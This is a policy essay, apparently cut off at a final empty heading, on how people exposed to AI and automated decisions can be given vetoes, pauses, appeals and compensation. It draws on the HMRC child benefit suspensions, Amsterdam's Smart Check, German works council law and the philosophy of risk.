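# Veto and repair for people who bear the risk of AI decisions

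## Who decides, who bears the risk, and what veto and repair mean

Veto and repair are two ways to protect people who could be harmed when a computer system makes or shapes a decision. A veto is the power to prevent or halt a decision or deployment, and the organisation using the system may not simply override it. Repair means reversing a wrong decision, remedying the harm and correcting what caused it. AI systems now suspend accounts, deny medical care, rank workers and act on other people's behalf, and the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who chose the system.

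HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it relied on records that included unused airline bookings, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) describes a family in Britain who missed a trip to Italy because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Officials recorded them as having emigrated. The article also describes a family whose trip to Norway fell through along with the wedding they were going to.

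The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched airline data against the list of claimants and told HMRC which of them seemed to have left the country and stayed away. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from these matches between August and October 2025. It suspended payments immediately and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. A family cut off by a machine-learning model would have been in the same position, although this case involved only data matching.

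Most of the people the scheme picked out had done nothing wrong. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that about 14,400 of 23,700 closed cases had turned out to be eligible. In Northern Ireland it was 744 of 826, partly because residents flew out and came home through the Republic and over the land border, where there was no airline record of their return. The National Audit Office's press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure and describes it differently, as over 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning. The scheme did find real overpayments to some 9,300 people, and HMRC puts the savings at about £60 million, none of which went to the families who lost money in the meantime.

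### Three roles

Sven Ove Hansson and Hélène Hermansson, who work on the ethics of risk, developed a method for such cases that begins by sorting people into roles. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) lists the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker. He calls these roles "distinct but compatible", meaning that one person may hold any or all of them. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations of roles before weighing benefits, fairness and rights.

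A risk-bearer is a person or group who suffers the harm if an AI system's decision is wrong, whether or not they use the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or shape decisions. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and may be a different company from the deployer.

| Person or organisation | Decides? | Benefits? | Bears the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
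| Someone who plans their own budget with an AI tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Chooses the ride, not the software | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian near the taxi | No | Perhaps, if roads get safer | Yes |
| HMRC | Yes | Yes, through savings | Hardly |
| Eligible child benefit claimant | No | Slightly, as a taxpayer | Yes |

A pedestrian hit by an autonomous car is the clearest case of a non-user who bears the risk of AI decisions. Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an autonomous car that Uber was testing struck and killed her. She had not ordered the car or agreed to the test. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision, can also put non-users at risk. For example, if an agent negotiates for one person, its mistakes may harm the other party.

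A person's role can also change along a supply chain. Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, imagine a teacher who grades essays with a language model. The teacher is a deployer in relation to the students, but in relation to the company that supplied the model, the teacher is one of the people who may suffer from the model's faults.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) applies Hansson's method to blockchain networks and singles out two worrying combinations of roles. In the first, someone decides and benefits without comparable exposure to the risk, which encourages risk-taking. In the second, someone bears the risk with no benefit and no say. The two tend to occur together, as with HMRC and its eligible claimants. The taxi passenger is better placed, since the ride may well be worth the risk, but someone else still decides how safe the software has to be.

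Hermansson and Hansson's seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, set out in full, make the diagnosis finer. They ask:

- how far the risk-bearers benefit from their exposure
- whether the split of risks and benefits is fair
- whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair
- how far the risk-bearers decide on the exposure themselves
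- whether they have the relevant information
- whether some of them cannot be informed or included
- whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure

Eligible claimants fare badly on nearly every count. They had no part in the decision and learned of it when the money stopped, and the children whom the money supports could hardly have taken part. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also report the objection that paying people to accept a risk can look like a bribe. This objection has force when money is offered beforehand, but much less when it is paid to someone already harmed, because that payment is not made in exchange for consent.

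The word "risk-bearer" could mislead by suggesting that these people chose to take a chance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann: people who choose to use AI take a risk, while those affected face a danger that they often cannot avoid in practice. This report uses "risk-bearer" for both groups, without implying that they agreed to the risk.

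Experts seem to think the exposure is heavy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to AI risks. They ranked users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power as the least. Affected stakeholders include employees and members of the public who may never use the system. These rankings are judgements, not counts of injuries, but Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, give a reason to take them seriously. They argue that complex models, trade secrets and individually tailored outcomes make it harder for affected people to detect, prove and contest a harm. When outcomes are tailored, people who cannot see how the system treated others have little to compare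 their own treatment with.

### The powers on a timeline

What a risk-bearer can usefully do depends on when they get the chance.

| When | Power | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| While the deployer is planning | Veto over deployment | Risk-bearers prevent the use of the system |
| Before a decision about one person | Refusal | An individual veto: choosing not to be subject to an automated decision, usually in favour of a human one |
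| Between a decision and its effect | Pause | A delay during which the risk-bearer can object |
| While the system is running | Stop | An interruption of the system |
| After a decision | Appeal | A request that the deployer or an independent body reconsider |
| While an appeal is undecided | Interim relief | Temporary protection, such as continued payment |
| Once an error is known | Repair | Reversal, making good the harm, and correcting the cause |
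| Once the error may have hit others | Look-back | A search for everyone harmed by the same fault, including those who never complained |

The order can vary because a system may run for years, with individual decisions made throughout. An appeal is worth little without meaningful human review, in which a trained person reconsiders the decision, looks at the evidence and has authority to change the result. Each of these powers also needs a usable path, meaning a process that risk-bearers know about, can afford, can complete in time and can win.

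The child benefit scheme's safeguards came mostly after payments had stopped. Claimants had no veto and, at first, no pause. To get their payments restored, they had to complete a form. For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, the letter ran to 14 pages with over 70 questions, compared with six pages for other destinations. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls. At the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries, and it began to restore some payments automatically after checking payroll records. That check was a partial look-back, because it could help people who had not yet proved their eligibility. Even so, the National Audit Office found that by mid-November HMRC had completed only about 76% of the enquiries into claimants it confirmed as eligible, rising to 93% by the end of December.

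HMRC gave people a month to show that they were eligible before it suspended them only in the second rollout, in March 2026. That month is a pause in the sense used here. A pause would have harmed the first group of families far less than being suspended and later receiving an apology did.

Later stages of the process repaired some of the harm. Marks reports around 300 formal reconsiderations by the end of April, some of which changed a finding from ineligible to eligible, and HMRC backdated payments to the people it reinstated. By April 2026, 51 claimants had received a total of £3,200 in compensation beyond the arrears, or roughly £63 each. When auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low totals for complaints and compensation. The low compensation total could mean that few claimants had serious problems, but it could equally mean that thousands of parents did not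 know they could ask for compensation, or decided that proving distress was not worth another form. HMRC could not give the auditors an average time for restoring payments, so its own data cannot show which explanation is right.

### Why a staff check is not a veto

HMRC removed a good safeguard after its 2024 pilot. In the pilot, experienced staff checked the payroll system for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which ruled out 12% of matches before anyone received a letter. For the full rollout, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on and used temporary workers. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. According to the National Audit Office, officials made this decision at an operational level with no formal risk assessment, and nothing required them to notify the Home Office or the cross-government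 board that had approved the scheme.

Nobody who stood to lose money could have blocked that change. This is the difference between oversight by the deployer's staff and a risk-bearer's veto. Staff can catch a great many errors, and the pilot suggests that these did. But they work for the deployer, which can move them, hurry them or replace them, and it will be most tempted to when the checks are slow and expensive. There was an Uber employee at the controls of the car in Tempe, too. Herzberg had no control of any kind. (How to make review by staff worth having is a question for the section on appeals.)

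Naming the people at risk does not give them a say in the decision either. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a method for documenting the ethical case for an AI system. Whoever prepares the case must identify the groups that bear risk, argue that the system does them no unjustified harm, and record the risk that remains for each. This is useful, and it would have forced HMRC to write down what suspension does to an eligible family, but HMRC would still have made the decision.

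Hodel and Kotut propose a very strong form of veto, in which AI systems should affect people, even indirectly, only if those people have explicitly approved them. Operators would state what a system is for and how it should behave, then seek informed approval before it affects anyone. People could complain if a system affected them without their approval or in ways they had not approved, and this might lead to penalties or a halt to the system. Hodel and Kotut concede that universal approval is infeasible in practice, and they would not accept complaints based only on political or aesthetic dislike. Their ideal is more useful as a measure of how far ordinary practice falls short than as a rule. A workable scheme has to choose among weaker powers, which the next section discusses.

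### What risk regulation leaves out

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI by requiring organisations to assess and reduce risks in advance. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), calls this risk regulation and argues that it "typically is not structured to make injured people whole." Regulators who take this approach usually assume that people will use the technology, and try to fix it so that they can. They deal best with harms they can measure, so injuries to dignity or privacy tend to get less attention. When prevention fails, there is often no compensation scheme, and AI risk regulation largely lacks any process in which an individual can be heard after the harm. Kaminski adds that regulators learn from lawsuits what is going wrong, and that without them the rules can become outdated.

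Orwat and colleagues give the best argument on the other side. If affected people struggle to notice and prove a harm, a system that waits for them to sue will miss most of it, so somebody has to act beforehand. This is a sound argument for prevention, but not for relying on prevention alone, because the people it fails to protect are injured and still struggle to detect and prove the harm. Regulators who act beforehand also decide how much risk is acceptable for other people, which is partly a question of values.

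Kaminski wrote about American proposals and a draft of the EU's AI Act, and did not claim that every law has the same gap. The EU's data protection law includes both individual rights and risk rules, and Hodel and Kotut note that the AI Act allows complaints about systems that break its rules. But a complaint may get a system corrected without the complainant receiving any compensation.

### A worked example

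The rest of the discussion uses an invented example with numbers simple enough to calculate with. A benefits agency pays 50,000 households $1,000 a month. Its AI flags 1,000 households a month for suspension over suspected fraud, and 150 of those flags are wrong. This AI is far more accurate than HMRC's travel data proved to be.

The AI produces 1,800 wrong flags a year, even though 85% of its flags are right and it flags only 2% of households. A manager who sees only those percentages could consider it a success. If the agency acts on every flag immediately, a month of suspension withholds $1 million, of which $850,000 was not owed and $150,000 was. That $150,000 is 0.3% of what the agency pays out in a month, but each of the 150 wrongly flagged households goes without its whole payment.

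## Choosing between a veto, a pause, an appeal and compensation

The benefits agency in the worked example wrongly flags 150 households a month. It could let households block a suspension, delay each suspension, hear appeals afterwards, or pay for the damage. Lawyers and philosophers debated this kind of choice long before benefits decisions were automated. They wrote mostly about factories, cars and land, but much of their work applies here.

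### Consent or payment

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplies the standard terms. An entitlement is a legal decision that one side should prevail, for example that a factory may pollute or that its neighbours may breathe clean air. The law must then settle how strongly to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, which "gives the seller a veto". Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. A veto over an AI decision is a property rule, and compensation for a wrong decision is a liability rule.

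The main reason for liability rules is that agreement can be too hard to reach. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would each pay $100 to have a park there, a total of $10 million for land its owners value at $8 million, so everyone could gain from a sale. But an owner who guesses that there is $2 million to spare has a reason to hold out for more of it, and if enough owners do so, the town gets no park. A public body can prevent this by setting the price and compelling the sale. Agreement is even harder to reach for accidents, because a driver cannot find and bargain with everyone the car might hit, so a rule requiring consent beforehand would end driving.

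The weakness of a liability rule is that outsiders set the price and may set it too low. If one owner asks $12,000 when the neighbours sold for $10,000, outsiders can't tell whether the owner is bluffing or really values the place that highly. For the same reason, Calabresi and Melamed would not simply charge a thief for the goods. The official price is an estimate, so a thief who is willing to pay it may still value the goods less than the owner does. The thief also knew whom to approach, unlike the driver, and could have made an offer.

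AI systems differ in whether their operators can identify beforehand the people they put at risk. The operator of a driverless car, like a human driver, cannot know which pedestrian it will endanger. A benefits agency has the name, address and bank details of every household whose payments it is about to suspend. HMRC also had these details, and used them to send the letters. So neither the agency nor HMRC can use the usual excuse for acting first and compensating later, that nobody could have asked beforehand.

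This does not mean the agency should need consent. Of the 1,000 households it flags, 850 are not entitled to the money, and they would refuse a suspension as readily as the 150 who are. A veto over suspension would therefore cost the agency $850,000 for every month it lasted. In Calabresi and Melamed's examples, everyone knows who owns the land, but here the dispute is about who is entitled to the money. A pause and an appeal are both ways of finding out, but the household keeps the money during a pause and loses it during an appeal unless there is interim relief.

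When bargaining is difficult, it also matters who holds the right at the start. If a factory pollutes the air of 10,000 neighbours, they will struggle to pay it together to stop, because each hopes the others will pay. If the factory could more easily buy them out, Calabresi and Melamed would give the right to the neighbours, unless the neighbours were clearly better placed to avoid the harm. A delivery platform can reach all its couriers with one message, while the couriers may have no way to find one another. On this reasoning, the couriers should hold the right at the start, and the platform should have to offer to buy it from them.

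Calabresi and Melamed describe two further arrangements. In the first, victims may stop an activity but must compensate whoever they stop. Their example is a factory that burns cheap coal beside a rich neighbourhood and employs poor workers, where it seems fair for the homeowners to pay for cleaner fuel. In benefits cases, the people harmed are usually the poorer party, so charging claimants for interrupting a faulty fraud-detection system would be perverse, although a government could pay on their behalf. The second arrangement makes an entitlement inalienable, so its holder cannot sell it. A right to appeal is a good candidate, because a company could otherwise collect waivers from people who need the job or the account too badly to argue.

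### Does imposing a risk require consent?

The case for consent starts from Hansson's claim, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), that people have a prima facie right (one that stands unless something outweighs it) not to have others expose their health or property to risk. If they have this right, anyone who wants to expose them to such a risk should ask for their consent.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gives several reasons why compensating people afterwards does not do as well as getting their permission first. Compensation that leaves the victim exactly no worse off gives the other side the whole gain. If a company would pay up to $1,000 for permission and a person would accept $200, they might have agreed on $600, but full compensation after the event is only $200. Compensation can also leave fear unaddressed. Someone who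 hears that a neighbour collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour lucky, but the same person would spend the month in dread if told "I may break your arm next month and pay you $2,000". People who felt that dread but escaped injury would get nothing. Compensation also fails when no amount could make up for the injury or when the injurer cannot pay.

Nozick adds that few people would worry about temporarily losing a car on the same terms, so the strength of the argument depends on what is at stake. A suspended streaming account is like the car, but a household's main income is closer to the arm. A parent who had read about the HMRC scheme might well hesitate to book a flight.

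Real consent is hard to get. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) note that consent must be informed and voluntary, and that automated decisions tend to fail on both counts. People often do not know that a system is judging them, and a defendant whose court uses risk-scoring software cannot move the case to a court that does not. The poorest people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent means the least. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes uses. In practice, a strict consent rule might add more boxes to tick without producing real consent.

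Even perfect consent would leave the holdout problem. If every patient in a city could veto a hospital's scheduling system, one refusal would deny it to all the others, and nobody could tell whether the patient who refused was honestly afraid or wanted a better deal.

A more general difficulty is that almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Hansson observes that if imposing a risk required actual consent, you could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and we would end up in "a society of stalemates". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways out, ignoring risks below some threshold and allowing risks in return for compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both. Nozick had already seen that people who believe stealing a penny violates a right have no principled threshold below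 which a probability is too small to count.

Refusal can also move a risk onto someone else. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if sent in, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker might still decline to sacrifice the repairman. But if the repairman could veto being sent, his refusal would pass the danger to neighbours whom nobody had asked. The same problem could arise in milder form in any hospital that lets patients refuse an AI's assessment and wait for a doctor. If doctors are scarce, each refusal makes the queue longer for others.

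### Compensation and fair exchange

Nozick replies with a compromise that lets people impose a risk without asking when asking is impossible or very expensive, provided that they compensate and the act is not of a kind people dread. He admits that he has no exact principle for the cases in between. He also considers the legal philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that people would willingly let others impose ordinary risks on them in return for the freedom to do the same. Nozick thinks this is workable but not quite fair, because a child who dies from such a risk never got to use that freedom.

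Hansson reaches a fuller answer by revising a simple rule in stages. Accepting any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody would let one person suffer for another's profit. Requiring that the benefit go to the person at risk would let her stop all traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' driving. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks, so that she accepts their driving and they accept hers. The exchange can involve different kinds of risks and benefits, since someone may live beside one factory and buy the products of another. Because such exchanges could still give a sheltered class large gains and people with dangerous jobs almost none, Hansson's final rule accepts a risk only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

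This is a better standard for AI decisions than universal consent. Fraud checks help an eligible claimant if they keep the benefit affordable, so she can reasonably accept some chance of being wrongly flagged. It is harder to establish whether the system is fair to her. HMRC's travel data failed far more often for families in Northern Ireland than for claimants overall, and it is difficult to see what those families received in exchange.

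A fair exchange must also settle what is owed to the few who are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to a piece of falling aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. Before anyone is hurt, each of them has only a tiny complaint. If an arm is worth $1 million, compensation for the risk alone is $1 per person, and Jeb receives no more than that. Endörfer finds this callous. It was foreseeable that somebody would be hurt, so a society that permits flying owes the victims compensation for their actual injuries. The benefits agency can likewise predict that about 150 eligible households will be flagged each month, though not which ones, so it cannot treat each error as unforeseeable bad luck.

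### The argument from legitimacy

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a different reason to favour appeals in particular. It argues that people accept power over them when they can question its decisions, get an impartial review by a set deadline, and receive an explanation and a remedy. This draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which found that people are more willing to accept even an unfavourable decision if they have had a say and understood the reasons. Accuracy alone does not have this effect, so the agency's 85% figure would not reassure a household that cannot find out why its money stopped.

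Public acceptance is a poor test of whether power is rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish whether people believe power is rightful from whether it is, and note that people stop questioning systems they use every day. Abiri's evidence includes a survey in China in which merely putting a policy into legal form made respondents see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. An appeal process could pacify people in the same way without correcting anything. Abiri recognizes this danger and warns that appeals which change nothing teach the public that the process is a performance.

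Stone and Mittelstadt also doubt that good procedure can give anyone the right to decide. A brilliant investment record does not entitle someone to run a friend's finances, even if they would do it carefully and listen patiently to complaints. They look instead to democratic authorisation, which bears on whether affected groups should have a veto before deployment. For individual decisions, the argument from legitimacy is a good reason to offer an appeal alongside other protections, but not in place of a pause, because a household can lose its home while waiting for a fair hearing.

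### Criteria for choosing

Six features of a decision do most of the work in choosing a protection.

| Criterion | Points towards a veto or pause | Points towards an appeal and compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the harm | The deployer can restore what it took |
| Time until harm | Harm comes before anyone could hear an appeal | Harm builds up slowly |
| Number affected | One fault could hurt thousands at once | Errors are isolated |
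| Cost of delay | Little is lost by waiting | Waiting is itself dangerous |
| Cost of false alarms | Halting a sound decision is cheap | Halting a sound decision is expensive |
| Ability to pay | The deployer could not cover the losses | The deployer has money or insurance |

The more people a system affects, the stronger the case for stopping it before it fails, but the less practical it is to give each of them a veto over the whole system, because one holdout could block it for everyone. A vote, a representative body or a pause for each individual avoids this problem.

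Delay and false alarms are easy to confuse. Delay burdens everyone who waits, including people whose objection is right, as when a patient needs treatment tonight. A false alarm halts a correct decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a suspected fault in an aircraft engine. Almost everyone would rather delay the flight and find the engine sound than take off and find it faulty, because a crash is much worse than a late arrival. When an AI blocks a suspicious bank transfer, wrongly stopping it and wrongly releasing it are closer in severity, and holding the transfer for an hour may be wiser than either releasing it or closing the account.

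On ability to pay, Nozick raises an awkward point. Forbidding risky acts to anyone who could not pay for the damage will stop many people who would never have caused any, such as a driver with epilepsy who might have driven safely for life. He suggests that those who gain in safety may owe such a person something for a serious loss of freedom. He does not extend this to a manufacturer who wants to use a dangerous but efficient process, and a company that wants to run a dangerous AI system looks much more like the manufacturer. Compulsory insurance is often a milder answer than a ban, at least where the possible loss is small enough to insure. (Some frontier AI risks are not, and they have a section of their own.)

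### When a 14-day pause pays for itself

As a numerical example of these criteria, suppose the benefits agency waits 14 days after notifying a household before suspending its payments, and that an eligible household that responds in time never loses a payment.

The pause costs money because the 850 correctly flagged households each receive about $500 more than they should, $425,000 altogether. The agency recovers 60% of this later and never sees the other 40%, so it loses $170,000 a month. On the other side, assume that a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm to a household, through late rent, expensive loans and so on, and that a timely response avoids all of it. The pause breaks even when

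170,000 ÷ 2,000 = 85 households respond,

which is about 57% of the 150. If 100 respond, the pause avoids $200,000 of harm and comes out $30,000 ahead. If only 60 do, it falls $50,000 short.

The value of the pause therefore depends on how easy it is to use. An agency that sent a form as long as HMRC's could get a 40% response rate and conclude from its own figures that pauses waste money, even though a shorter form would have changed the result without any change to the AI.

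The break-even point also moves with the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Monthly loss from the pause | Responses needed | Share of wrongly flagged households |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $170,000 | 85 of 150 | 57% |
| Harm is $1,000 per household | $170,000 | 170 of 150 | Impossible |
| Harm is $5,000 | $170,000 | 34 of 150 | 23% |
| Harm is $20,000 | $170,000 | 9 of 150 | 6% |
| Pause lasts 28 days | $340,000 | 170 of 150 | Impossible |
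| 600 of the 1,000 flags are wrong | $80,000 | 40 of 600 | 7% |

The last row uses roughly HMRC's error rate, and at that rate the pause is an easy choice. The 28-day row shows that a longer pause isn't always better. Each extra day costs the agency about $12,000, so it is worthwhile only if it brings in about six more eligible households. Improving the notice may achieve more than extending the pause.

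One fair objection is that this calculation adds the agency's losses to the households' losses as if they belonged to one person, which Hansson criticises conventional risk analysis for doing. But the sum can be redone from a claimant's point of view. Spread over all 50,000 households, the pause costs $3.40 each a month. Households face an average 0.3% monthly chance of a wrong flag, and at $2,000 per wrong flag the expected harm is $6. The break-even response rate is still 57%. But a family with no savings would probably pay more than $6 to be rid of a small chance of losing $2,000, so for them the pause is worth having at a somewhat lower response rate.

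Compensation can replace a pause only if the agency pays without waiting for people to ask. If it had to pay $2,000 to all 150 households, the bill would be $300,000 a month, and it would choose to pause whenever it expected more than 85 responses. A liability rule is supposed to create this incentive, but the incentive disappears if few people claim. If only 10% claimed, the agency would pay $30,000, and even a pause that worked perfectly would save it only that much while costing $170,000. Nozick likewise argues that having to pay when caught may not deter wrongdoers who usually escape detection.

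Irreversible harm changes the design of the safeguard as well as the calculation behind it. If the harm is $170,000 per household, a single response justifies the pause. For greater losses, such as a home or a parent's health, any price is rather arbitrary, and the response rate is no longer the main question. A pause protects only the people who answer, and those who are ill, have moved or cannot read the letter are among the least likely to do so. To protect them, the agency would need a stronger rule that bars it from suspending a household until a staff member has reached someone there and checked the facts.

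## Giving affected groups a veto before deployment

A group veto applies while the agency is still deciding whether to use a system, whereas a pause protects households one at a time after the agency has chosen it. The timing matters because an automated system applies the same rules to everyone, so a small error in its data can affect a large part of the population, as Orwat and colleagues point out. Setting up a group veto takes five steps: identify who is affected, choose who speaks for them, define what they may block, set a deadline, and provide a way to resolve deadlock.

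Amsterdam took the first two steps with Smart Check, an algorithm that scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for investigation. In late 2021 its developers presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council advised the city to stop the project in March 2022, according to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and they objected to how much personal data the system used. Their concern about proportion was reasonable, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

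The developers removed age and some other variables, then ran the pilot anyway from April to August 2023. That November the responsible alderman ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the elected city council agreed the following April. The city says the Participation Council played a crucial role. But the developers could accept its edits and ignore its conclusion, so it was consulted but had no veto.

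Amsterdam's case is also a good argument against giving such groups a veto. More than half of the investigations that caseworkers started under the old method found nothing wrong, and caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city hoped that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Blocking it meant keeping the caseworkers' errors, so a group with a veto needs test results for the existing process as well as the new one. Even then, the results may be hard to interpret. The city reports that the pilot seemed to produce fewer false positives and that the test for bias was inconclusive, while the journalists write that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

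### Who is affected

A veto can belong to the members of a defined group or to everyone exposed to the risk. German labour law takes the first approach in the Works Constitution Act, under which the employees of a workplace elect a works council to represent them. Employees are easy to identify, but the rule leaves out job applicants rejected by a hiring system and couriers classed as self-employed. In 2025 the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, asked the federal government to extend the Act to people who are formally self-employed but work much as employees do.

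Exposure to the risk is a fairer test of who should hold a veto, but it is harder to apply. The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave a veto over a waste repository to the state that would host it, but gave one to a tribe only if the site lay on its reservation. Nevada could therefore veto a repository at Yucca Mountain, but the Western Shoshone, who claim the mountain under an 1863 treaty, could not.

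A benefits agency already knows whom it pays, but it would still have to consider people who will apply next year.

### Who speaks for them

| Representatives | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates whom the group elects | They answer to the people at risk | Minorities may lose every vote |
| A union or association | It has staff, money and experience of bargaining | Non-members have little say |
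| A panel that the deployer appoints | It is quick to set up and can include people with direct experience | The deployer can pick agreeable members or abolish the panel |
| Elected politicians | They have the authority to refuse | Risk-bearers may be a small or unpopular part of the electorate |
| People drawn by lot | The draw reaches people who belong to no organisation | Members need time and training, and nobody can vote them out |

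Amsterdam's Participation Council no longer exists; the city discontinued it as of 2024.

Even an elected body may lack the authority to object. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, describes a German case in which a branch's works council asked a court to prohibit headsets that the council believed could be used for monitoring. The Federal Labour Court held that the headsets affected more than that branch, so the local council was not the responsible body. A higher-level council may understand the technology better, but the people wearing the headsets did not choose it directly.

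The Works Constitution Act gives one minority, young workers, extra protection. Workplaces with at least five trainees or employees under 18 elect a separate youth delegation. If most of its members think a works council decision seriously harms young workers, they can defer it once, for a week, while the two sides look for agreement. They can also vote in the works council on matters that mainly concern young workers. A benefits agency could give disabled claimants the same two rights on a claimants' panel.

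Representatives need to understand what they are voting on. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working life, reports that Austrian works councils have made limited use of their rights over surveillance technology, often because they lack expertise. German law now treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, and the employer pays, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington.

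Many people have no representative. Only 7% of German workplaces have a works council, according to research reported in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mitbestimmung im Betrieb*. These are mostly large firms, so they cover about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996. The other employees cannot use a right that depends on an elected body until they organise an election.

Some American cities have tried a remedy that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. Their ordinances require the elected city council to vote in public before the police acquire surveillance technology. Under Oakland's 2018 ordinance, a privacy commission reviews each proposal first, and any resident can speak. However, only the council can refuse a proposal, and the neighbourhoods that the police watch most may have few of its seats.

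### What they may block

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over "the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Co-determination means that the employer needs the council's agreement. The Federal Labour Court has long held that the rule covers any device suitable for monitoring, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains. The rule therefore applies even if the employer promises not to monitor anyone.

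According to *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), guidance from the employers' association Südwesttextil, this covers most workplace AI. But the guidance also mentions a Hamburg court that found no right of co-determination where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts. That gap could be large, since more than half of German employees already use AI at work, often unofficially, according to the trade union federation DGB (2026).

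An employer that introduces a system without the works council's agreement risks an injunction. Covington notes that a court can block the roll-out or suspend a system already in use, and may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. Works councils formed after a system was introduced can still claim the right to co-determination. This right also covers AI-based principles for assessing staff and guidelines for selecting them, for example when a tool filters employees for redundancy.

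Works councils have much less power over the wider effects of AI. Under section 90, an employer planning to use AI in working procedures must inform and consult the council, but doesn't need its consent. If the change is big enough to count as restructuring, the council can enforce a social plan to compensate employees for their losses, but it cannot prevent the restructuring. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, German workers have protection close to a property rule for monitoring and a liability rule for job loss. The EU's AI Act adds only a duty to inform workers' representatives before a high-risk system comes into use, and lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

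Unions can bargain for limits that no statute provides, if they have enough leverage. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, struck against video game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI copies of performers' voices and movements. Its members ratified an agreement in July 2025 that requires companies to get a performer's consent for a digital replica and disclose how they will use it. Performers may also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This term protects the union's leverage, which came from the companies' need for its members' work. If companies could keep using replicas to produce new lines, the next strike would hurt them much less.

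A clause weaker than a veto may only give a union a good case after the AI has been deployed. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news company Politico had broken its union agreement by launching AI tools without the promised notice and human oversight. The agreement provided for 60 days' notice and a chance to bargain, but not a veto, and Politico had published AI-generated summaries of political events well before the ruling.

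*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing down in advance the grounds for vetoing military use of AI research. Committees could halt a transfer or deployment on grounds such as surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, but could not block research or publication. Members from the surveilled communities would have as much decision-making power as the technical experts. Fixed grounds are a good idea for civilian systems too, because they make it harder to use a veto simply as a bargaining tactic.

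The quantitative case for the proposal is weak, though. Its model divides responsibility among the organisations in a chain and assumes a 95% chance of coordination at each link. With six organisations, the enforceable share is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. The model simply assumes that a veto raises this share to 100%. Sahoo and colleagues accept that hostile actors could capture a veto body, and call for research on real veto decisions.

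### How long they have

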